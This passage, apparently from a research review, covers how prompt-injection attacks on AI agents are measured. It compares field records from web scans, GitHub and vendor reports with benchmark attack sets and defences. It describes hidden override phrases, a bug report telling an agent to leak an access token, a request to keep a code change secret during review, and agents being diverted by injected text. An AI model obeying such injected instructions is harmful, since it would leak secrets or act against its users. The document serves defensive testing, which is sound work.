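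Two large collections of faults can agree perfectly even if the individual programs in them differ, and a tester usually has one program to test. Algorithm faults were the largest class in five of the six C programs with more than 50 faults each, so there is a real trend. But they made up 56.8% of the faults in ScummVM, which runs old adventure games, and 15.4% in the text editor Joe. Checking faults made up 8.1% in ScummVM and 44.9% in Joe. Differences between programs largely cancel out in the pooled figures. The pooled C distribution would put about 20% of the weight in the wrong classes for ScummVM, and about the same for MinGW, a set of programming tools, although Duraes and colleagues treat Joe as the only deviation from the trend.

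The argument also moves from broad classes to the specific faults that a tool injects. The IBM study did not classify faults by construct, so its agreement with the C study is not evidence about the 18 specific types. The Java faults can be compared by type, and only seven of their 16 most frequent types were also among the most frequent in C. A missing AND, the second most common fault in C, is not on the Java list. Types that cannot occur in C, such as extending the wrong class, made up 7.1% of the Java faults. The C study also has no counterpart to IBM's trigger table. A fault of the right type can still be in an unrealistic place, as Natella later found for many of G-SWFIT's faults.

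Field records also leave out some faults. The open-source corrections contained no information on timing, so Duraes and Madeira excluded that class, which made up 13.2% of the IBM faults. If timing faults are included, the weight in the wrong classes for the IBM system doubles to about 15%. It is also unclear how common these faults are, because two studies of the same operating system gave very different impressions. Ng and Chen gave synchronisation faults a weight of 63.5% for MVS, but they derived it from records that predate ODC and use different categories, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

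Timing faults belong to a larger group whose effects depend on timing or on complex interactions with the rest of the system. Natella reports that this group made up 20–40% of software faults in recent field studies. Techniques that change a program's code are not designed to reproduce such conditions. Large design faults are also left out. The C study counted 41 of them, and both of their types are on the list of 18, but no G-SWFIT operator can imitate the absence of a whole capability. This omits 6% of the faults in C, but function faults were 16% in the Java programs.

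How much these gaps matter depends on what the tester wants to estimate. If 7.5% of the weight is in the wrong classes, the estimate can be off by at most 7.5 percentage points, as long as the test measures the success rate within each class correctly. That margin may be acceptable when about half of all faults cause a failure, but it is too large to be useful for an outcome as rare as the damaged files in Ng and Chen's study.

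The field studies therefore support using the C list as a starting point for choosing which faults to inject when nothing better is available, but not using its proportions to forecast how a particular system will behave. Similarly, when someone borrows another company's attack records to test an agent, the kinds of attack will probably carry over better than their frequencies.

### From bugs to security holes

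Some bugs are also vulnerabilities, and researchers have studied those in the same way. In *Mapping software faults with web security vulnerabilities*, Fonseca and Vieira (2008) classified 655 security fixes from six widely used PHP web applications. All the fixes were for SQL injection or cross-site scripting, two flaws that, like prompt injection, let data act as instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that changes the command an application sends to its database. In cross-site scripting, the attacker's text becomes part of a web page and runs as code in other visitors' browsers.

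A single fault type accounted for 76% of the corrections. In these cases, the programmer had not called a function to clean or convert the input before using it. Missing "if" statements made up only 5.5%, although many people believed they were the main source of such flaws. Programmers usually cleaned suspicious input and let it through rather than testing and rejecting it.

This result shows the risk of using general fault data for a security test. G-SWFIT's operator for missing function calls skips every call whose return value the program uses. A cleaning function is useful only for its return value, so the operator would never inject the most common vulnerability in the study.

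The proportions again varied between programs. According to Duraes and colleagues, the missing cleaning function made up 87% of the corrections in WordPress but 35% in PHP-Fusion. PHP-Nuke alone supplied 45% of all the data. The counting rules also affected the figures. If one change fixed two vulnerabilities of the same kind, the researchers counted it twice, and if one vulnerability needed two changes, they counted both. Basso and colleagues found 67 security faults in Java programs, of which 54% were algorithm faults, the class that includes missing calls. In the PHP study, the share was 86%.

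In *Analysis of Field Data on Web Security Vulnerabilities*, Fonseca, Seixas and colleagues extended the study to 11 applications in Java, C# and Visual Basic, where they found fewer security problems. One likely reason is that these languages don't allow text in a variable meant for numbers, which blocks a common route for SQL injection. They also examined the scripts that attackers had written to exploit such flaws, and observed that attackers consider some vulnerabilities more important than others. A list of vulnerabilities weighted by the number of corrections can therefore differ from one weighted by the number of attacks.

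Fonseca, Vieira and Madeira, in *Evaluation of Web Security Mechanisms Using Vulnerability & Attack Injection*, used the PHP data to build a tool that creates vulnerabilities and attacks them. The tool first explores the application while two probes record its traffic with the browser and the database, which shows where each input ends up. It then searches the source code for a protection that fits one of the known patterns, such as a function that converts an input to a whole number before it enters a database command, and removes that protection. Finally, it generates and carries out attacks on the resulting vulnerability.

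Testers can use this to measure security products. To test a scanner, which searches an application for vulnerabilities, they inject some and count how many it finds. Because they know where each one is, they can also count the ones it misses, which is rarely possible with a real application. To test an intrusion detector, they run the attacks with the detector on and record which ones trigger an alarm. Fonseca, Vieira and Madeira tested two leading commercial scanners and a detector for SQL injection, and found weaknesses that the developers could fix.

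The detector's score is harder to use as a forecast than the scanner's. The vulnerabilities come from field data, but the tool generates the attacks itself, using inside information about each vulnerability it has just inserted. It also discards vulnerabilities that it can't attack successfully. The score is therefore a detection rate for this tool's attacks, and real attackers may send a different mix.

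The same limitation is more serious for AI agents. Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model itself, so testers can't find a missing line of code in a correction and recreate the fault by deleting similar code elsewhere. They can still use the fault researchers' method, but they have to apply it to records of attacks instead of corrections.

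## Records of real attacks on AI agents and their gaps

Fault researchers drew their weights from 408 faults at IBM or 668 in open-source programs, each confirmed by a programmer who fixed it. Nobody keeps a comparable list of attacks on AI agents, so a tester has to piece the weights together from scans of public text, security companies' reports and vulnerabilities disclosed by researchers. These records cover different populations, and the choice of record can greatly change the test.

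### A scan of 1.2 billion web addresses

The largest record comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and got 27,860 matches. Many of these were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles that quoted an injection. After grouping the matches and checking them, partly by hand, they kept 12,075. They also ran the phrases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which added 3,312. The full record has 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

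The Common Crawl part has about 10 injections per million addresses. Censys and Shodan returned only matches, so they can't give a rate. The paper's abstract reports all 15,387 injections against the 1.2 billion addresses, which would give 13 per million.

Khodayari and colleagues then worked out what each injection was for:

| Purpose | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
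| Protecting content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.08% | 10 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several purposes. Nearly all the disruptive texts ask for garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition. The researchers class these as offensive, but the host counts suggest that many are defensive. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 carry disruptive text and 1,795 carry text that protects data, so at least 1,617 must carry both. One text tells the AI to return random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. Its author is presumably trying to spoil a scraper's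 data, not to harm somebody who asked an assistant for a summary. The texts that expose AI visitors are also mostly defensive. Some job adverts, for instance, ask any AI writing an application to include a phrase that reveals its use to the employer.

Attackers ask the AI to reveal its developer's standing instructions in nine of the 13 attempts at data theft, and ask for secrets such as access keys in the other four.

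About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code or HTTP headers (technical information the server sends with the page). Website authors hid most of the others with styling, such as white text on a white background. Only 236 were still online and visible to a human reader when the researchers checked.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Other people wrote the rest, in places such as job postings and forum comments. AgentDojo places its attacks where outsiders can write, so they resemble a minority of the injections on the web.

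The texts are also very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates that differ from one another by more than a few words, and 54 of these account for 95% of the injections. Some of the repetition comes from a few large sites, because a sentence added to every page of a site counts as one injection per page. Five of the ten most widespread templates appeared on only one or two hosts each, and together these five account for 4,274 injections, or 28% of the record.

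To test whether the texts work, the researchers drew 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one. They presented every page in four forms, and the injections succeeded in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). When the models were given plain text with the page's code stripped out, they followed the injection in 3.9% of runs, and those in the smallest size class did so in 8%. The rate was 1.1% with the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% with the server's full response.

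Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the page's structure, which can show a model that text was hidden. That is plausible, but other things changed too. A quarter of the runs on full responses ended in an error because the input was too long for some models. Only the full response includes HTTP headers, so any header injections in the sample could not have reached the model in the other three forms, and those runs would count as failed attacks.

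The models in these trials also had no tools. They only wrote summaries, so they had no access keys to leak and no way to make a payment. The rates therefore measure how often an injection changes what a model writes, and an agent's rate of harmful actions could be higher or lower.

### A search for known phrases

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections attempt a direct task override, which tells the model to drop its current instructions and do something else. They call this technique universal and suggest that defenders focus on it first.

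Their search method explains much of this result. They collected phrases from earlier research, blog posts and published demonstrations, then created variants by swapping in synonyms, such as "forget" for "ignore" and "commands" for "instructions". They recorded a text only if it contained one of these 3,963 phrases. The list also covered attempts to give the model a new role or extract its context, so the search could have found injections that don't tell the model to ignore its instructions. But an attacker who adds a payment request to the line items of an invoice would probably not use any of the listed phrases.

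Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, tried a similar search on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They searched a month of discussions for 3,721 phrases and filtered the matches down to 123 candidates. They read these and found that 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing prompt injection. They then switched to looking for text that GitHub does not display to human readers, whatever its wording.

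This search found attacks that contain no override. In one, someone requested a new command for a small game on the chat service Discord, where a coding agent implements users' requests. The hidden part of the request asked the agent to award the requester a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review. It doesn't tell the agent to ignore anything, and it reads like part of the specification. A few such cases aren't enough to estimate how common these attacks are on the web, but they do show that a search for known phrases misses a real kind of attack.

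The 99% figure is therefore best read as describing injections that use familiar wording. In an attack set built from the web record, a filter that blocked the 3,963 phrases would stop every attack, because each one had to contain a phrase to be included. The same filter would let the Discord request through. The finding that 54 templates cover 95% of injections has the same weakness, since unusual wordings are most likely to be missing from the record.

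### Attacks on agents that read GitHub

Many software projects now use agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write code. These agents often hold access tokens, and they read text that anyone with a GitHub account can post. Nakibly and Babo collected all 95.1 million public bug reports, requests and proposed changes that users created between June and September 2026. They added about 47.6 million older items and comments from an archive, for a total of 142.7 million.

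They found hidden text in 4.9 million of these. Two language models filtered it, and a further check removed text that came from projects' own templates. The researchers then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and judged that 2,281 contained hidden text addressed to AI, but that only 43 of those were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. Two-thirds of the 2,281 were messages from projects to their own agents, such as a note that one agent had claimed a task and others should leave it alone.

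The 43 attacks look very different from the injections on the web. Nineteen (44%) try to steal secrets, and another 16 try to use the agent's privileges for the attacker's benefit. More than half address a particular one of the project's agents, and nine name that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project's setup first. One was hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini command-line tool. It addressed the agent that looks for duplicate reports, claimed the agent was in maintenance mode, and told it to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

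Part of the difference comes from definitions. Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack only if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests, so a website owner's notice to scrapers might not qualify. But the gap remains large under the broadest definition. Attempts at theft make up 0.8% of all hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub, ten times their share of the web record. This is probably because attackers looking for credentials go where agents have them.

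The GitHub record also has weaknesses. Of its 43 attacks, 11 are the same text, which one account posted in 11 of its own repositories to ask any agent working on them to star its projects and follow it. Counting these as one attack raises the share of theft from 44% to 58%. Some of the attackers may also have been researchers. Nakibly and Babo excluded harmless probes that were clearly tests, but they kept those that send data to public request-capturing services, which security researchers favour and criminals can use just as well. Both work for Radware, which sells security products, although they have published every finding with the reason for its label.

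Their review also shows how wrong automatic labels can be. The second language model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. The other 11 attacks had a different label until a person read them. If a tester had taken weights straight from the model's labels, more than 95% of the items counted as attacks would have been something else.

### Reports from companies with something to sell

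In April 2026, Google reported on its security blog that it had searched Common Crawl for well-known injection phrases. Its researchers used the company's Gemini language model to judge the intent of each match, then had people check the results. They found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI away. They saw only a few attempts at data theft, and the example they described was a website author's experiment. Some pages told the AI to delete all the files on the user's computer, but the researchers thought these were unlikely to work.

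This matches the web record's main finding that pranks and self-promotion far outnumber theft. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases.

Google also reported that detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. A Common Crawl snapshot has between two and three billion pages, so the number of detections could vary by up to half because of snapshot size alone. Google does not state whether it corrected for this. It also has a reason to understate the threat, because it develops AI assistants that read the web, and a reason to overstate it, because it sells security services.

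Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks are more alarmed. In Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, they describe prompt injection on the web as "actively weaponized". Their most striking case is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. This is evidence of a criminal motive, but the researchers know of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

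Unit 42 describes 12 other cases, and in four of them the attacker tries to make an agent spend money, for instance by sending the attacker $5,000. A tester who copied these cases would make a third of the attack set about payments. In the data behind these cases, the three most common intentions were irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unauthorised payments are not among the three, so their share can't be more than 9.5%. The published cases therefore overstate that share at least threefold, presumably because attempts to take money make better examples than requests for irrelevant output, such as a recipe.

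The percentages are hard to use as weights because Unit 42 gives no totals. The three shares are about as consistent with six, three and two cases out of 21 as with thousands of cases. Unit 42 also rates severity by what the attacker asked for, whether or not the attack could work. It rates a web page comment that tells an AI to delete its database as critical, while Google's researchers regarded similar texts as mostly experiments or pranks. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells products that detect such pages, and the Unit 42 article names four of them in its summary.

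Each record's findings depend heavily on its method. In Unit 42's classification, visible text made up 37.8% of delivery methods, whereas Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 1.5% of their injections as visible. Nakibly and Babo could not have found a visible attack because they searched only for hidden text. The records also overlap. An instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's cases and the web scan's examples, so a tester who pooled the two could count some texts twice.

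Later reports point to more criminal interest. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, though neither they nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

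Shared templates are weak evidence of organisation, because people can copy a sentence from a blog post. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 373 hosts, but it was a request for random numbers, which is an unlikely aim for an organised campaign. The reports of payment fraud are more useful because they give a tester good reason to include that class of attack, though they don't show how much weight to give it.

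### Vulnerabilities that researchers disclose

Much of what the public knows about weaknesses in deployed agents comes from researchers who broke them on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory. Four days later, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported a flaw that an attacker could have exploited with a single phishing link. Nakibly and Babo list several earlier demonstrations on coding agents, in which researchers extracted credentials from three commercial products and leaked private code through a public bug report.

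These disclosures are good evidence that an attack is possible. They are often more detailed than anything in the field records, because the researchers know what they did and whether it worked. But they reflect what researchers choose to study, and researchers have good reasons to favor prominent products, new techniques and serious consequences. A second team that finds the same flaw has little new to publish. Four disclosures in ten days in July may reflect when the teams finished their work, and they don't imply that attackers were busier than in June.

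A disclosure counts once, like a fix to a web application, no matter how many people later exploit the flaw. The numbers are also much smaller. Microsoft researchers have classified six disclosed attacks, too few to give meaningful proportions.

Disclosures may be more useful as a guide to what attackers will do later. Google's researchers looked for data-theft techniques that others had published in 2025, saw no significant use of them on the web by early 2026, and concluded that attackers were not yet using them at scale. By the summer of 2026, however, people on GitHub were trying to steal tokens from agents, for instance through a public bug report, a route researchers had already demonstrated. A tester can reasonably include a disclosed technique before anyone has seen it in a real attack, as long as the tester doesn't treat its inclusion as evidence that it is common.

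### What the records leave out

To weight a test for one agent, a tester needs to know the mix of attacks that the agent will read, but most of the records lack a suitable denominator. Unit 42 gives shares without totals, and Google gives a rise without a starting point. The GitHub record is unusually good because it has an exact count of new bug reports and proposed changes for four months. But it counts texts, and an attempt takes place only when an agent reads one, so a hostile page may produce no attempts or, on a popular site, thousands. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, so the average page an agent visits is probably safer than the average page in the archive.

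Denominators also matter for trends. Between June and September 2026, hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items. The number of new items grew by 55%, so the number of such texts rose by a factor of about 3.4. Someone who saw only the counts would overestimate how much more often an agent encounters such a text. It would be a larger error to treat either increase as a rise in attacks, because the fastest growth was in projects' messages to their own agents.

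Web scans are also better at finding long-lived injections than short-lived ones. A crawler that visits a page once a month has about a one in ten chance of catching an injection that stays up for three days, but it will always catch one that stays up for a year. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for year-old copies of their Common Crawl pages, and about two-thirds of the pages that had one already contained an injection at that time. A site owner's standing notice lasts this long, but a criminal who sets up a page to defraud one company's purchasing agent has good reason to take it down once it has worked.

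The most serious gap is in private channels. An office assistant mostly reads email, shared documents, calendars and internal chat, none of which appear in Common Crawl or on GitHub's public pages. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the threat to assistants that combine many such sources and notes that an attack may need no input from the user. The companies that run these services are in the best position to count attempted attacks, and outside researchers can't search private inboxes.

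Injections could be much more common in such channels than on the web. Nakibly and Babo cite a study of résumé screening that found injections in about 1% of résumés, roughly a thousand times the rate per web address. An applicant knows that an AI system may read the résumé, and stands to gain a job if the injection works. Senders of invoices may have a similar incentive, but the résumé figure doesn't measure how many of them act on it.

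The scans also do not show whether any agent read the text they found, or whether it refused or obeyed. Successful attacks may go unnoticed, and companies that notice them may prefer not to publicise them. Failed attempts leave even less trace unless a filter blocks and logs them, and filters tend to recognise the same familiar phrases as web searches. Competitions in which people attack agents for prizes record failures, but the contestants may not behave like criminals.

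Missing data on outcomes does less harm than missing data on attempts, because a tester can replay an attack to find out how often it succeeds. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. With hidden comments removed from the input, it carried out none. Replaying attacks could measure success rates for any agent, but it can't show how often attackers try each class of attack, which testers need to know to set the weights.

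### A test weighted by frequency

Suppose a tester treats the web record as representative and draws 100 attacks from it in proportion to their frequency. About 55 will ask the agent for garbage, and about 10 will promote something. There is a 92% chance that none will try to steal data. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such attack, the tester would need to draw more than 3,500.

The result also depends heavily on which record the tester uses and what counts as one attack. The table shows how many of every 1,000 attacks would aim at theft under six reasonable choices:

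| Source of the weights | Attempts at theft per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Web, all injections | 0.8 |
| Web, injections with an offensive purpose | 1.2–1.5 |
| Web, share of hosts with such an injection | 4.9 |
| GitHub, all hidden text addressed to AI | 8.3 |
| GitHub, attacks only | 442 |
| GitHub, attacks only, counting the repeated post once | 576 |

The highest figure is nearly 700 times the lowest. An overall success rate can hide this difference. Suppose an agent obeys 2% of attempts at theft and 10% of all other injections (both numbers are invented). The overall success rate is 10.0% with the weights for all web injections and 6.5% with those for GitHub attacks, which makes the agent look safer in the second case. But out of 10,000 attempts, the web weights imply 0.17 successful thefts and the GitHub weights imply 88. If a stolen access token does much more harm than a page of random numbers,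 the expected harm is far higher in the case with the lower success rate.

The tester can deal with this by stratified sampling, which means running enough theft attempts to measure their success rate and applying the weights afterwards. The weights should come from the record closest to the agent's work, which for a coding agent that reads public bug reports is the GitHub data. That record has only 43 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that attempt theft runs from about 30% to 59%, and it would be wider if the calculation accounted for repeated posts. No comparable public record exists for an assistant that reads private email, so any weights for it are assumptions.

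## What existing attack sets for agents contain

A tester who has no field weights can still check that an attack set includes every kind of attack that matters, but needs a list of kinds to do so. Chang and colleagues built such a list from nine properties and used it to label six disclosed attacks and nine published benchmarks. They found that a very large set can still contain few kinds of attack.

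### Nine ways in which attacks differ

Each property, or dimension, has two categories. Most of the examples below involve a user who asks an agent to summarise an invoice or a web page:

| Dimension | Category that benchmarks favour | Less common category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted: an email from outside the company | Trusted: the same email from a colleague |
| Fragmentation | Single: one web page holds the whole instruction | Multiple: two pages hold half each |
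| Visibility | Visible: the text appears on the page | Hidden: the text is in a comment in the page's code |
| Interpretability | Direct: the text is in plain English | Encoded: a human reader would have to decode it |
| Conditionality | Unconditional: send this invoice to the attacker | Conditional: send it only if the user asks to pay it |
| Agent state | Unchanged: send this one invoice | Changed: save a rule in memory to send every invoice |
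| Topic | Off-topic: replace the summary with an unrelated advert | On-topic: report a lower total |
| Effect | Actions: pay the invoice, though the user wanted a summary | Content only: report $50 instead of $500 |
| User's task | Disrupted: send a report to the attacker instead of the supervisor | Preserved: send it to both |

Chang and colleagues included a dimension only if it captured something the others missed and affected which defences work. For example, some defences rerun the agent with the user's request masked and check whether it still takes the same actions. An attack triggered by a payment request stays dormant in such a rerun. A filter that inspects each web page separately may let both halves of a split instruction through. Deleting a hostile email doesn't help once the agent has stored the attacker's rule in memory, and the agent may later trust that rule.

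Fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality are the only dimensions a tester can judge mainly from the attack text. Topic, effect and disruption depend on what the user asked for. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to pay the attacker's account. If the user wanted a summary, the payment is a new action, and a check on which tools the agent calls could catch it. If the user asked the agent to pay the invoice, the attack changes only the recipient, and the agent would pass the same check because the task calls for a payment. The other three dimensions depend on which sources the system trusts, what it shows to people, and whether it keeps memory between sessions. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the attack, the user's task and the system together. Their labels describe what the attacker intends, so a label doesn't change when a weak agent fails to carry out the attack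 properly.

The six disclosed attacks all worked against real products:

| Target | What the attack did | Less common categories |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tools for agents | A public bug report led the agent to publish data from private projects | On-topic, preserved |
| Claude's skills feature | Invisible characters in a trusted instruction file told Claude to run a command | Trusted, hidden |
| macOS Terminal | A spreadsheet cell caused the model's reply to leak other rows when the user asked about one customer | Conditional, content only |
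| Claude Computer Use | A PDF of setup instructions contained an encoded destructive command | Encoded, on-topic, preserved |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A document about Einstein planted a lasting rule in memory after the user answered a question | Conditional, changed state, content only, preserved |
| The coding agent Devin | Two web pages together got the agent to expose its files to the internet | Multiple |

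No two attacks have the same nine labels, and pairs differ on nearly four of them on average. Chang and colleagues chose these cases for their differences, so their variety doesn't indicate how often each kind occurs. But the cases show that attackers can use the less common categories in practice, and five of the six attacks combine at least two of those categories.

### Nine benchmarks with the same labels

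Most attacks in the nine benchmarks are visible, single-part, direct and unconditional, and do not alter the agent's memory. Of the six disclosed attacks, only the one on GitHub tools is like this. The other kinds of attack in the benchmarks come mainly from sets that researchers built to study one property, such as StepJack for attacks in several parts and Trojan Hippo for attacks that wait in memory. A developer who runs only a general-purpose set will miss most of these other kinds.

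Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't add new attacker goals to a set. LLMail-Inject, which comes from a public competition, contains 208,095 unique attacks on an email assistant. Their wording varies greatly, which is useful for testing a filter, but the competition's four scenarios fix the attacker's goal and the intended effect, so Chang and colleagues labelled the set by scenario.

A set can also include two categories without ever combining them in one attack. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair allows four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. The nine benchmarks together leave 19 of these (13%) untested. Of the 36 combinations that take both categories from the right-hand column of the first table, 15 (42%) are untested, compared with four of the other 108 (4%).

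These figures favour the benchmarks, because a combination counts as tested if a single case of it appears in any one benchmark. They also cover only pairs of properties, although the nine dimensions allow 512 complete descriptions. However, Chang and colleagues did not examine every published benchmark, so another set may fill some of the gaps. The labels also depend on judgement. For example, booking a hotel and booking a flight count as different topics, and a looser rule would relabel some off-topic attacks as on-topic.

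Filling all 144 combinations would improve coverage but wouldn't make the set representative. The benchmarks mostly contain visible attacks, whereas most of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' web scan were hidden. A set with equal numbers of each would not match the web either.

### Forty attacks and forty variants

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the missing kinds of attack affect the score. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's original office suite with a random attacker goal. A language model rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. It could change the attack text and, if necessary, the user's task. A second step checked the labels and accepted 35 variants on the first attempt and the other five within three.

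The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive recent model from OpenAI. On the 40 original cases, no attack succeeded, with or without a defence, and the undefended agent completed every user task. On the variants, seven attacks succeeded without a defence, or 17.5%. The table gives the results on the variants for Luna and for an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, Luna | Attack success, Llama | User tasks completed, Llama |
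|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.5% | 25% | 35% |
| CaMeL | Plans the actions without seeing outside data, and enforces rules on tool calls | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's request | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| DeBERTa detector | Uses a small model to classify text as an injection | 7.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and delete injections | 7.5% | 5% | 35% |

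The defences also differed in how much they interfered with user tasks. Luna completed 90% of these tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 27.5% with CaMeL. PromptArmor and the detector stopped the same number of attacks, so comparing them on attack success alone would miss this difference. Meta SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, also followed 17.5% of the variants.

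The main test used one model, one suite and few cases. Seven successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 32%, and the results for MELON and no defence differ by a single case. The increase from the originals to the variants is better supported. A difference of seven successes to none is unlikely to be chance, and the success rate also rose on both additional models, from 5% to 25% on Llama and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini.

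The cause of the increase is less clear. Original and variant cases can differ in the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success, and Chang and colleagues warn against attributing the increase to the labels alone. In one of their examples, the original attack is an instruction to email every file in the user's cloud storage to a stranger. The content-only version is an instruction to add a line to the agent's answer naming the stranger as a support contact. The second instruction is much easier to carry out unnoticed and does much less damage. Such variants could therefore have a higher success rate but a lower expected loss.

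The 17.5% also doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed, because Chang and colleagues chose the variants for their properties, not their frequency. If one real attack in ten were of this kind and the agent resisted all the others, the overall success rate would be 1.75%. The experiment shows that a class of attacks can work on an agent even when the attack success rate on 40 AgentDojo cases is zero.

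### Fixed wording and a simple filter

Many attacks are off-topic partly because of how researchers build these sets. AgentDojo pairs goals with tasks, which produces many cases with little effort, but most goals then have little to do with the task. A fixed template, such as a claim that the message is important, wraps each goal in the same words. Wang and colleagues found that all five benchmarks in their survey use templates that aren't tailored to the task. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) list eight benchmarks, none of which adapts its attacks to the defence. They note that some injected requests only ask the model to name the world's longest river.

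Templates can be realistic, since the injections in the web scan were also very repetitive. But a set made only of templates leaves out tailored attacks like those on GitHub.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI to test attacks that depend on the task. In one type, the user asks the agent to do one thing if a document meets some condition and another if it doesn't, and the attacker plants a false fact that makes the agent do the wrong one. In others, the attacker corrupts a calculation or changes a value that the agent copies into a payment. They tested several defences on GPT-4o mini. Two of these, MELON and Progent, stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent call an unauthorised tool, but few attacks on values, conditions or calculations. MELON also did poorly on Chang and colleagues' content-only variants, because a defence that checks for suspicious actions has little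 to detect when the attacker changes only the content of an authorised action.

A defence can also score perfectly because the standard attacks are easy to recognise. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed a simple filter between an agent and its tools. A second language model reads each tool result along with the user's request and rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection. They used the same instructions for the filter on four benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent:

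| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, filter |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench, with added data-theft attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

In their abstract, Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the last row contradicts this. They attribute the remaining 16.3% to the benchmark's scoring. Some of the attacker's tools are harmless, so the filter leaves the text about them in place, but the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack.

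They found a larger problem in the same benchmark, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them. When they removed this step and let the agent pick from the full list, the attack success rate without any defence fell from about 74% to 9%, so most of the apparent vulnerability had come from the test. AgentDojo had milder faults. In some cases the attack text replaced information the user's task required, such as the amount of a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. Correcting these cases and some overly strict checks raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 61% to 72%.

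Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the filter again in AgentDojo's Slack suite to test its 0% attack success rate. The standard attacks still failed. Seven new templates, which disguise the instruction as harmless background information, succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and an attacking model that revised its text after each failure brought the total to 30%. The filter was still much better than PromptArmor, which let through 75.5%. The original 0% therefore reflected both a fairly good defence and a weak attack set, and readers could not tell from the benchmark score alone how much each contributed.

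### Diverted agents and completed attacks

An attack set also needs a rule for what counts as success, and this rule can affect the result more than the choice of agent. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and the forum Reddit. The attacker could write issues, posts and comments like any other user, but could not alter the page around them. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and adding the attacker as an owner. Combining each goal with two user tasks and two ways of delivering the instruction gave 84 cases.

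Evtimov and colleagues scored each case twice. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. Separately, ordinary code checked whether the attacker's whole goal had come about. The table shows four of the 13 configurations:

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its instructions | 16.7% | 0% |
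| GPT-4o mini, trained to give web content low priority | 53.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% |
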